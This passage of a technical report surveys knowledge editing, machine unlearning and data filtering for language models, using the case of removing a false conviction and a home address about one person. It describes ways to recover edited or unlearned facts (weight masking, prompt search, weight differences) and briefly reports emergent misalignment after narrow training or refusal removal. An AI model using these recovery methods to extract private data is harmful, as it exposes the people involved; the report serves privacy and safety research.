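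The edits also damaged the model's general abilities. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on a yes-or-no reading test, and from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its score on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. Correcting facts about people could therefore weaken the model's safety training.

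The method also failed on two newer designs after 2,000 edits, with an efficacy of 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Phi-3's combined matrices interfere with the step that locates a fact, and that an extra rescaling step in Gemma 2 breaks the assumption that a change to the weights adds directly to the model's internal state. Edited models also sometimes wrote incoherent text even when their probability scores matched those in the original paper. The researchers couldn't establish whether the published code or the editing caused this. The company should read full answers from the edited model before relying on a score.

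Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, offer an explanation for the collapse. They derived upper limits on how far the weights can move as edits accumulate. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier ones, and logarithmically if it takes their keys into account, as AlphaEdit does. The limit doesn't grow with the number of edits if the method computes them all together from the original weights (batch editing). In their test on Llama 3 8B, sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit failed later than this, so the exact number of edits it can handle seems to depend on the set-up.

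Liu and colleagues also propose a sequential method that keeps a running record of past keys and, apart from rounding errors, produces the same weights as a batch edit after every step. The company could get much the same result more simply by keeping the original weights and a list of all corrections, then applying the whole list to those weights as one batch whenever a request arrives. It could also withdraw a mistaken correction by deleting it from the list. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, so a monthly batch would be practical for a small model.

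A newer method may remove the limit. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable results over as many as 2 million edits, while existing methods deteriorated over much shorter sequences. AlphaEdit also looked stable over the range its developers tested, so an independent test of UltraEdit would be valuable.

Ordinary training is no safer for adding one fact after another. O'Neill and colleagues taught a 4-billion-weight model 20 facts in sequence and then asked about the first 19. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when they taught the facts with repeated sentences and 46% when they used varied examples. Retention depended mainly on how they taught the later facts. The model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about an earlier fact after learning ten later facts from repeated sentences, and 44% to 48% after learning them from varied examples. The repeated sentences also changed the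 weights more, which may explain part of the difference.

Even with varied examples, accuracy on a mixed test of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after training on the 20 facts. When the model forgot facts it had been taught with repeated sentences, 68.8% of its wrong answers about them contained material from a fact it had learned later. This is a risk for a company that corrects personal information, because a question about Ana might bring up a correction meant for another customer.

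### Where an edit works best

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best where causal tracing locates a fact, and found little relationship. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, the study measured the tracing effect at several layers and the success of a ROME edit at the same layers. The correlation was near zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

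Meng and colleagues had found that tracing and editing results matched because they compared averages over many facts. Middle layers do well on both measures on average, but the averages don't show which layer is best for a particular fact. ROME achieved at least 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and with other goals, including erasing a fact. Tracing results were related to editing success for only one of these goals, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

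The engineers therefore don't need to find where the model stores the claim that Ana was convicted before they edit it. A successful edit also doesn't prove that they changed that location, because the edit may work by adding a new signal strong enough to override the old one.

### The old answer under the new one

Holmov and colleagues found evidence of this. They made thousands of edits with ROME and MEMIT, then trained one mask to reverse as many as possible. A mask is a pattern that sets selected weights in an edited layer to zero. When they applied it to edits it had not been trained on, in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the original answer became more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of them, up from 0% to 7% before masking. The mask set 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights to zero.

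The training and test facts covered the same ten kinds of relation, but the mask could not have stored answers to facts outside its training set, so those answers must have come from what remained in the model. In a stricter comparison, the masked model's top prediction matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases. When the researchers applied the mask before editing, the edit success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that edits depend on the masked weights.

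Their analysis suggests that an edit writes an unusually strong signal at the subject's name, and that later layers attend to it so much that the old fact no longer reaches the output. In GPT-2 XL, the original answer had an average probability of 0.045 before editing, while the new answer had an average probability of 0.87 after a ROME edit. This fits the earlier finding by Hochman and colleagues that a model often has a second route to the same fact.

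Recovering an edited fact may not require access to the weights. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) presents MEMENTO, a method that searches for additions to the prompt that bring back the old answer. Across three models and five editing methods, it recovered 80% of edited facts that it had not used in the search, and 49% when limited to ordinary text. Some of this may come from better recall in general, since the method also raised recall in unedited models by 53.9% relative to normal use. The researchers caution that recovering an answer doesn't show that the old fact is intact in any particular place. For a privacy request, however, it is a problem if the answer can be recovered at all.

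Forgetting through later training can also leave traces. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model taught with repeated sentences failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, the statement of the fact kept 69% of the log probability it had gained when the model learned it. The researchers did not show that anyone could recover an answer from this trace.

The edit itself can also reveal information about the fact it changed. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of a ROME update may reveal which layer it changed, and that the edited matrix can help identify the kind of fact. Someone with both the original and the edited weights could also subtract one from the other. The difference is Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, which contains the direction of C⁻¹k. With an estimate of C, they could compute the direction of the key and compare it with the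 keys of candidate names. If the company published both versions, someone could use this method to link the correction to Ana.

### Editing as a form of unlearning

Some researchers nevertheless propose editing as a way to unlearn. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) treats unlearning as an edit whose new value is a refusal, and tests whether leading editing methods can compete with those designed for unlearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit and WISE, which keeps its edits in a side memory, are effective baselines for unlearning. They are particularly good at removing knowledge from the original training and at producing refusals that suit human readers.

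A well-phrased refusal is useful, but it only suppresses the old answer, and the results from Holmov and colleagues give a reason to expect that the answer is still in the weights. It also differs from the response of the retrained reference model, which would treat a question about Ana like one about any other stranger. Anyone who compares the two models can tell from the special refusal for her name that somebody has intervened.

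### The conviction and the address

For the false conviction, an edit has an advantage over methods that need a forget set. The engineers only have to specify a subject, a prompt and the right answer, so they can correct the claim even if no training document contains it. They should write a small batch of statements about her record in varied wording, add the reverse statement about the surveyor who was really convicted, and apply all the edits to the original weights at once. They then need to test facts that follow from the correction, try different question formats, confirm that the model still gets her profession and the other surveyor's record right, and read whole answers for invented details.

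If the old claim returns under an unusual prompt, it could still harm Ana, but ordinary users will mostly get the right answer. The company should keep the corrected record wherever the product uses retrieval, because it can also supply the date and source of the correction.

The address is different because a single successful extraction reveals it. There is no harmless false address to write in its place, and a refusal leaves the original open to recovery. Published recovery rates are mostly for short answers about well-documented subjects, so they may overstate how often an attacker could get a full street address, but no company should rely on that. An edit would give Ana little more protection than the output filter already does and could damage the rest of the model, and the company still could not honestly tell her that it had erased her address.

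## Unlearning by further training

To unlearn Ana's address by further training, the engineers train the finished model a little more, using a forget set that contains the address and a retain set of other text. This makes the address less probable, ideally without changing anything else. Unlike an edit, this method doesn't need a replacement address.

Xu and colleagues describe most of these methods with one objective, a quantity that the training minimises:

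J(θ) = a · forget loss(θ) + b · retain loss(θ) + c · distance(θ, θ₀).

θ is the current weights and θ₀ is the original weights. The forget loss is high while the model is still likely to produce the address. The retain loss is usually the ordinary prediction error on the retain set. The optional last term penalises moving far from the original model. The engineers choose a, b and c to set how much damage they will accept in exchange for forgetting. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

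### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training makes the right answer more probable, and gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set. If p is the probability that the model gives to answer y after question x, then

forget loss = log p(y | x),

averaged over the forget set. This loss has no lower limit. Cutting the address's probability from 0.9 to 0.09 reduces the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹¹, when users would practically never see the address anyway. The training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the address, and the model needs those weights for everything else.

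*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result catastrophic collapse. In the paper's tests, the model's general performance quickly fell to zero and its output became gibberish. Forgetting also improved only briefly, because a model that writes gibberish doesn't resemble one that never saw the data. Engineers could stop the training early, but the right moment varied from run to run without a clear pattern.

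Gradient difference adds the retain loss to gradient ascent. This helps, but the forget loss can still grow without limit. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that the general performance of some models dropped sharply during this training and then partly recovered, while forgetting got worse again. Another simple method trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to give the same answer to commonsense questions.

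### NPO and its shrinking gradient

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO), which weakens the push as an answer becomes less probable. They adapted it from a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answers, which come from the forget set. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, so r starts at 1 and falls as the model unlearns. The loss for one answer is

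NPO loss = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive number that the engineers choose. The loss can't fall below zero. To see how strongly it changes the weights, first take its derivative with respect to r:

2r^(β−1) / (1 + r^β).

The original model stays fixed, so the gradient of r with respect to the weights is r times the gradient of log p. Multiplying the two gives

gradient of NPO loss = [2r^β / (1 + r^β)] · gradient of log p.

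Gradient ascent uses the gradient of log p, and NPO multiplies this gradient by a weight, the fraction in brackets. With β at 0.1, the weight is 1 at the start, when r is 1. It falls to about 0.77 at r = 0.01, where r^β is about 0.63, and to about 0.18 at r = 10⁻¹⁰, where r^β is 0.1. That last value of r is less extreme than it looks, because for a 20-token answer it means that each token is, on average, about a third as probable as before.

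A smaller β makes the weight fall more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but logarithmically under NPO. The proof doesn't cover language models, though their experiments showed the same contrast.

### SimNPO and short answers

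*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a weakness in how NPO compares the model with the original. At the start r is 1 for every answer, so NPO behaves like gradient ascent when the model is most intact. It also treats a firmly memorized answer the same as one the model barely produces. In the paper's tests, NPO was less successful on short answers than on long ones, and it largely failed on strongly memorized ones. Both problems may apply to Ana's address, which is short and which the model may have memorized word for word.

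Their method, SimNPO, drops the original model from the formula. It uses q, the average probability per token (the geometric mean), in place of r. For an answer of n tokens, and leaving out an optional margin that they usually set to zero, the weight on the gradient becomes

(1/n) · 2q^β / (1 + q^β).

Dividing by n stops long answers from dominating early training. With β at 3.5, the part after 1/n is about 0.82 when q is 0.9 and about 0.0006 when q is 0.1, so the push almost vanishes once the model no longer favours the answer. But the forget loss no longer ties the model to its original state, a drawback that *Unlearning That Lasts*, a 2025 paper discussed below, criticises in SimNPO.

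### RMU and the internal activations

The methods so far change the probabilities of answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced, changes the activations, the internal numbers that one layer passes to the next. The engineers pick a layer and a random direction u. For each token of a forget text, the loss is the squared distance between the layer's activation h and a point along that direction:

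forget loss = ‖h − c · u‖².

In this formula, c sets how far along u the target lies. For each token of a retain text, the loss is the squared distance between the current activation and the original model's activation, so the model keeps processing that text the same way. If the training works, a question about a forbidden topic produces activations that the later layers can't use.

The target direction matters even though RMU picks it at random. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced it with a direction associated with truthfulness. The model still unlearned the forget set, and its scores on a test of truthful answers rose. That side effect is welcome, but changing the target may also change behaviour unrelated to the request. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) adds that it is hard to tell from the weights what RMU has changed.

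### PISCES and the features of a concept

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that edits the value vectors in the feed-forward layers without further training of the model. One vector often contributes to several unrelated concepts, so PISCES first splits each vector into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a list of numbers as a combination of simpler parts.

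To remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter, software searches for features that strongly raise or lower the probability of tokens such as character names, and a person checks the selection. The software then finds the value vectors in which those features are strong, sets the features to negative values, rebuilds the vectors and writes them back into the model.

The researchers tested eleven concepts. After editing with PISCES, Gemma 2 2B kept 14.3% of its original accuracy on the removed concept and 84.1% on similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the removed concept was Harry Potter. After RMU, it kept 21.8% and 77.2%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods had nearly the same results on these measures. PISCES needed less computation than RMU, not counting the training of the autoencoder.

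The method works only if the autoencoder has a clear feature for the concept. It did well on golf and baseball, which had clear features, but worse on uranium, which didn't. An autoencoder is unlikely to have a feature for Ana's address. It might have one for addresses in general, but removing that would break ordinary requests for directions.

### What TOFU and WMDP measure

TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. A developer trains a model on all of them and then makes it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the developer knows exactly where the model learned about them and can use little compute to train a reference model on the remaining authors.

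The benchmark computes a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author: the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right answer, both adjusted for length. A model that knows the author usually has a low ratio. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's, and its p-value is the benchmark's measure of forget quality. A low p-value is evidence that the two models differ. Zhang and colleagues count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

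A high p-value shows only that the test found no difference, and with just 40 questions in the smallest task, it could easily miss a real one. TOFU also tests whether a model can forget everything about a person, while Ana wants the model to forget one fact and keep her profession. Maini and colleagues leave forgetting single facts to later work.

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge without containing usable instructions for causing harm. Researchers usually report the fall in accuracy on these questions together with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. WMDP doesn't list training documents to remove, so there is no model retrained without them to use as a reference. The usual target is accuracy near 25%, the level of guessing, but a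 model can score that low either because it has lost the knowledge or because the training has scrambled its answers on the topic.

### Results on TOFU

Maini and colleagues found that none of their four simple methods unlearned effectively. Fan and colleagues then compared several methods for making Llama 2 7B forget 10 authors. The last three columns of the table show how much of the right answer's wording the model reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1.

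| Model | Forget quality (p-value) | Retained invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | below 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| "I don't know" training | below 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
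| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

SimNPO passes the forgetting test almost perfectly and leaves world facts intact, but the score on questions about the authors it was supposed to keep falls by nearly half. TOFU's combined utility score reflects little of this loss, falling only from 0.62 to 0.58, because it averages several measures over all three kinds of question.

SimNPO did less well on news articles, where the model forgot too little of what it was meant to forget and too much of what it was meant to keep. On MUSE, a benchmark built from news and books, SimNPO reduced the model's score on the news to be forgotten from 62.9 to 44.8, while retraining reduced it to 33.3. The score on the news to be kept fell from 54.3 to 39.7 with SimNPO.

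### Why the ranking changes

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, built a common software framework for these benchmarks and compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 trial settings for each. They scored forgetting, utility and privacy. The privacy score is based on membership inference attacks, which use a model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data. The score is high when these attacks give the same results on the unlearned model as on the retrained one.

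The table shows all eight methods. IdkNLL and IdkDPO train a model to say that it doesn't know. AltPO trains it to give a plausible alternative, and UNDIAL trains it to imitate its own predictions with the unwanted token's score lowered. The last two columns are harmonic means, which a low score on any one measure reduces more than it would an ordinary average.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three combined | Without privacy |
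|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

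SimNPO comes first when all three scores count. Without privacy, gradient difference moves from last place to first and SimNPO drops to sixth.

The retrained model's scores explain the reversal. Its forgetting score is only 0.31, probably because a model can guess parts of many answers without having seen them. Gradient difference scores 0.97 because it makes the right answers far less probable than they would be in a model that had never seen them. On forgetting and utility alone, the retrained model would score about 0.47 and rank below six of the eight methods. Ranking by those two measures is therefore a poor guide to unlearning in the strict sense, for which the retrained model is the reference.

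Excessive forgetting could also expose Ana. If an attacker checks the probability the model gives to each address in her village and finds one far less probable than all the others, the attacker can guess that somebody trained the model to avoid it.

These results come from one model with a billion weights. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings based only on forgetting and utility, because computing the privacy score requires a retrained model, which a company wouldn't have in practice. That choice favours settings that forget too much, and may partly explain why NPO did so much worse on privacy here than on forget quality in the earlier comparison.

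Findings conflict on how well SimNPO preserves a model's utility. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO often moves the model far from the original and removes much of its utility, even with a retain loss, whereas Dorna and colleagues found no loss of utility. Different settings could plausibly explain the conflict. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes in settings can greatly alter the results, and that the best settings for one model or dataset often fail on another. The training loss is little help in choosing settings, because it keeps improving after the balance between forgetting and retention starts to worsen.

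Yang and colleagues shorten the search for good settings by averaging the weights of models from different runs, which often gives a better model than any single run. In their tests, this made the search 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient. An NPO run on a model with a billion weights took about 20 minutes and a quick test of the result about three seconds, so testing many averaged models is much faster than training again.

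### Damage close to the forgotten material

Unlearning does the most damage to facts that resemble the forget set. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference, performance on the remaining invented authors fell almost as sharply as on the forgotten ones. It fell less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts. For Ana, the facts most at risk are therefore her profession, her business contact details and what the model has learned about other surveyors nearby.

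Standard tests can miss this damage. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harmless questions in a context related to the forgotten topic. After RMU had removed hazardous biology from a model, it could still answer that chlorophyll makes plants green. When the same question followed a preface about biosecurity, the model wrote "This is a saaaa". Its MMLU accuracy fell from 56.4% to 29.4% when a WMDP question came first. The extra question might distract any model, but that wouldn't explain why accuracy fell much more with some unlearning methods than with others.

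In their explanation, RMU drives activations to a region that the later layers have never learned to handle, and a harmless question can end up there if it mentions the forgotten topic. Their method, RA², moves activations somewhere less disruptive. It collects typical activations from the retain set, called anchors, and pulls each forget-set activation towards the nearest few. In a higher layer, it also keeps the activations for retain texts close to the original ones. With RA², accuracy was 56.6% on ordinary questions and 43.0% after a WMDP question, so it avoided about half of the loss. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) changes only selected features, on the grounds that RMU disturbs all of them.

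The retain set also affects how well a model forgets. When Zhang and colleagues increased the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 5 while using NPO, utility rose throughout, but forget quality peaked at a weight of about 2. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the normal form of an answer, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer, as the reference model would. TOFU supplies an exact retain set, but a company has to assemble its own, which Maini and colleagues expect to be difficult. Xu and colleagues note that a forget set chosen for convenience may also leave out some of the documents that taught the model the fact.

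### One request after another

As with edits, the loss of general ability adds up over successive requests. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a second cause of damage. Requests often resemble one another, so unlearning one person's data partly erases the next person's before that person has asked. If engineers then apply the same training at full strength, they erase too much and harm the model further.

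In one experiment, researchers made a model unlearn five separate parts of TOFU in sequence, using NPO with a retain loss. By the time the model reached each later part, it already gave that part's answers a much lower probability than it had originally. For a similar amount of forgetting, unlearning that part did more harm than it would have done to the original model, and the difference grew over the sequence.

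Their method, ALKN, starts by training a copy of the model to know the unwanted material better. The difference between the copy's weights and the current ones, called a task vector, points towards that knowledge, so the software subtracts it:

new weights = current weights − λ · (copy's weights − current weights).

The number λ sets the strength of the change. When training the copy, ALKN sets an easier target for material that the model has already partly forgotten, confines each request to a limited set of weights, and changes weights tied to earlier requests more slowly. The model kept more than 95% of its utility after the full sequence of requests, while some other methods destroyed the model's utility. A drawback in Ana's case is that the company would temporarily own a copy that is better at producing her address, and must delete it afterwards.

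### Narrow training and wider misbehaviour

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In the best-known example, called emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that unlearning can have a similar effect. Models trained to stop refusing requests in one domain also gave misaligned answers in others. Concepts represented similarly to the unlearned one in the model's early layers were more likely to be affected. Adding a small amount of retain data from the affected domains largely restored the model's behaviour.

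This experiment removed refusals, which are part of a model's safety training, so it doesn't show that forgetting an address would make a model malicious. It is also unclear how much weight such findings deserve. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as contested, and cites evidence that the measured amount of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The company can still protect itself with little extra work by including examples of proper refusals in the retain set and repeating its safety tests after the training.

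### The choices for Ana's address

The forget set should target only the address, not the rest of the planning document. The engineers can write questions and sentences that lead to the address, in several formats and languages, and count the loss only on the address tokens. If they counted it on the other tokens too, the training would also make the words around the address less probable, including Ana's name.

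The engineers need a retain set of harmless material close to the address: Ana's profession and business contact details, other surveyors, and public places in her village. They should also include ordinary text and refusals. They should keep some of the nearby questions out of training and use them to measure the damage.

The engineers then have to decide how the model should answer when someone asks where Ana lives. AltPO's plausible alternatives are unsuitable for the same reason as a made-up address in an edit, and refusing only for Ana would again reveal that somebody had intervened. It is better to train the model to decline questions about any private person's home address, and to use NPO or SimNPO to lower the probability of Ana's address.

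SimNPO's correction for length suits a short address, but the published results conflict, so the engineers should try both NPO and SimNPO with several settings. RMU is a worse fit because researchers designed and tested it mainly to remove whole topics, and here it could disrupt answers to harmless questions that mention Ana.

It is hard to decide when to stop training without a retrained model for comparison. Dorna and colleagues recommend stopping once the model's behaviour has returned to what it would be without the data. The engineers can approximate this by inventing 50 addresses in the same village and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to them and to the real address. They should stop when the real address ranks somewhere in the middle. If it is the least probable, the training has gone too far.

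Finally, the company has to decide whether to act now or wait for other requests. As with edits, it can limit the accumulated damage by unlearning a whole batch from the original weights, but it then has to keep those weights, which still contain Ana's address, in restricted storage. The output filter can protect her in the meantime. It should stay on afterwards, because someone might still recover the address with a different prompt or a little more training, even if its probability is low in these tests.

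## Retraining without the data, and filtering it beforehand

A model that never trained on Ana's address has no hidden copy of it. The company can produce such a model by deleting the address from the training data and retraining from new random weights. The result is the retrained reference model itself, so it meets the definition of exact unlearning without any statistical comparison. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes retraining as a certificate for the person who asked for the deletion, because data absent from the whole run can't have influenced the model.

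The new run must not reuse anything from the old model, including text it generated. Developers often train new models partly on text from earlier models, and some of that text could contain the address.

### What full retraining costs

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 550 billion tokens therefore takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, or roughly 16,000 hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A model with 100 times the weights and 30 times the text would take 3,000 times as long, or about 48 million hours on the same chip.

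Retraining for each separate request costs about as much as the first training run, because leaving out one page saves almost nothing. The company would also have to repeat all its tests and the later training that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. But if the company is about to train a new model anyway, leaving out Ana's page adds almost no cost.

### Facts that survive retraining

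A model retrained without the data may still give the right answer. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) worked with a model of a billion weights and about 6 million Wikipedia articles. As a reference, they trained a model without the articles they wanted to remove. They counted a fact as known if the model assigned the right answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones. The reference model still met this test for some facts that appeared only in the missing articles, presumably because it could infer these facts from general knowledge or closely related articles.

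In the same way, a retrained model could combine a page that says Ana lives in the old schoolhouse with another that gives the schoolhouse's address. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) presents an unlearning method that looks for combinations of facts from which a model could rebuild the target, checks that each combination is valid, and selects a small set of facts whose removal breaks them all with the least damage. The company can apply the same reasoning to its deletion list. It should delete the sentence that places Ana in the schoolhouse and keep the schoolhouse's address, which other people may need.

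### SISA and its 20 shards

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for retraining with a method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer divides the training data into equal parts, or shards, and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange nothing during training, so a page can influence only the model whose shard contains it. To answer a question, software combines the models' outputs, for example by majority vote. To delete a page, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

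With 20 shards, one request affects 5% of the training. Suppose the company collects K requests, each for one page in a random shard, and handles them together. A given shard escapes one request with probability 0.95 and all of them with probability 0.95ᴷ, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

20(1 − 0.95ᴷ).

For 20 requests, this gives about 12.8 shards, or 64% of the full training. The figure is below 100% because some shards receive several requests and others none. For 60 requests it is 95%, so SISA saves almost no training.

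One person's request can also affect several shards. If Ana's address appears on 20 pages in random shards, removing all of them takes 64% of the computation of a full training run. The developer could put every page about Ana in one shard, but it would need to know in advance whom each page is about, and many pages mention several people. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping data from people who are likely to request deletion, but warn that this could make the system's predictions less fair.

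Slicing reduces retraining further. The developer divides each shard's data into slices, adds them one at a time, and saves the model before adding each one. To delete a page, the developer returns to the last version saved before that page was added and continues training without it. With R slices, one deletion takes on average 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the computation needed to retrain the shard's model. With 50 slices, that is about 3.4% of the computation for full training, instead of 5%. The developer has to store up to 1,000 versions, and must delete those saved after the page was added.

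The main drawback is lower accuracy. In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on images of house numbers. It lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on these simple tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 image categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and the share of images whose correct category was among the top five predictions fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting each model from one already trained on other data reduced such losses, but deleting anything from that earlier data would still require retraining everything.

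These were all classifiers, and sharding would probably degrade a language model more. A language model usually needs many exposures to learn a fact, and splitting 300 mentions among 20 shards leaves about 15 in each. Every model would also have to learn grammar and common knowledge separately. Running 20 full-sized models would take 20 times the computation for each answer, while smaller models would store fewer facts. Ghosal and colleagues similarly object that training a separate model or module for each source prevents the system from learning across sources.

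### Filtering before training

A developer can avoid some deletion requests by removing private or dangerous text before training. Researchers have mostly studied this with hazardous science. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. An optional second step used a small classifier to identify and keep the harmless ones, which took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped this step and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the main collection.

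The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. When they had to judge each possible answer to a hazardous-biology question separately, they scored close to chance. The researchers then trained them on hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this relearning more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after training.

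That attack matters less for Ana, because anyone who has the text needed to teach a model her address already has the address. In another experiment, closer to her case, the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. Hazardous knowledge quickly returned in models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations for a forbidden topic. It did not return in the filtered models, which suggests that they had no hidden knowledge for the extra training to recover.

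Filtering whole documents also removes useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic. In the strongest version, software replaced medical tokens with a marker and left them out of the training loss. The largest model trained this way, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computation. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which is close to medicine, but not in other subjects. Token filtering suits an address, which takes up only a few tokens of an otherwise useful page.

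Estimates of how much filtering slows relearning vary. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, recovering the medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts activations. After document filtering, it took 1.5 times as many as after RMU. *Deep Ignorance* reported a much larger advantage, but it used a different topic, different safeguards and a different measure of recovery, so neither paper's result is a general estimate of what filtering achieves.

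AI companies have also tried filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch. On a test of harmful capabilities, accuracy above random guessing fell by 33%, while useful abilities remained. For example, if guessing scores 25% and the unfiltered model scores 55%, the filtered model would score about 45%. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of an open-weight model, according to a document quoted by Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies reveal very little about their pretraining.

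### What filters miss

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision). An address filter with the same recall would miss 200,000 out of 10 million home addresses. It could easily do worse, since a home address looks much like a business address and telling them apart may depend on a sentence elsewhere on the page.

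The fraud claim would be even harder to filter out, because a false report about Ana looks like an accurate report about somebody else. Removing every report of a conviction would delete a large part of the news. Nobody can list in advance everyone who will complain, so the developer has to filter by category, such as private home addresses, and deal with everything else when someone asks.

A model can also get filtered knowledge through retrieval. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models answered hazardous-biology questions well. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages. If the planning document is still in the assistant's index, a retrained model can read Ana's address there.

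Adding false text to the training data is a poor way to make up for what a filter misses. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with incorrect biology text and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Further training on the false text often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, possibly because it made them better at exploiting clues in the test.

### Duplicates and differential privacy

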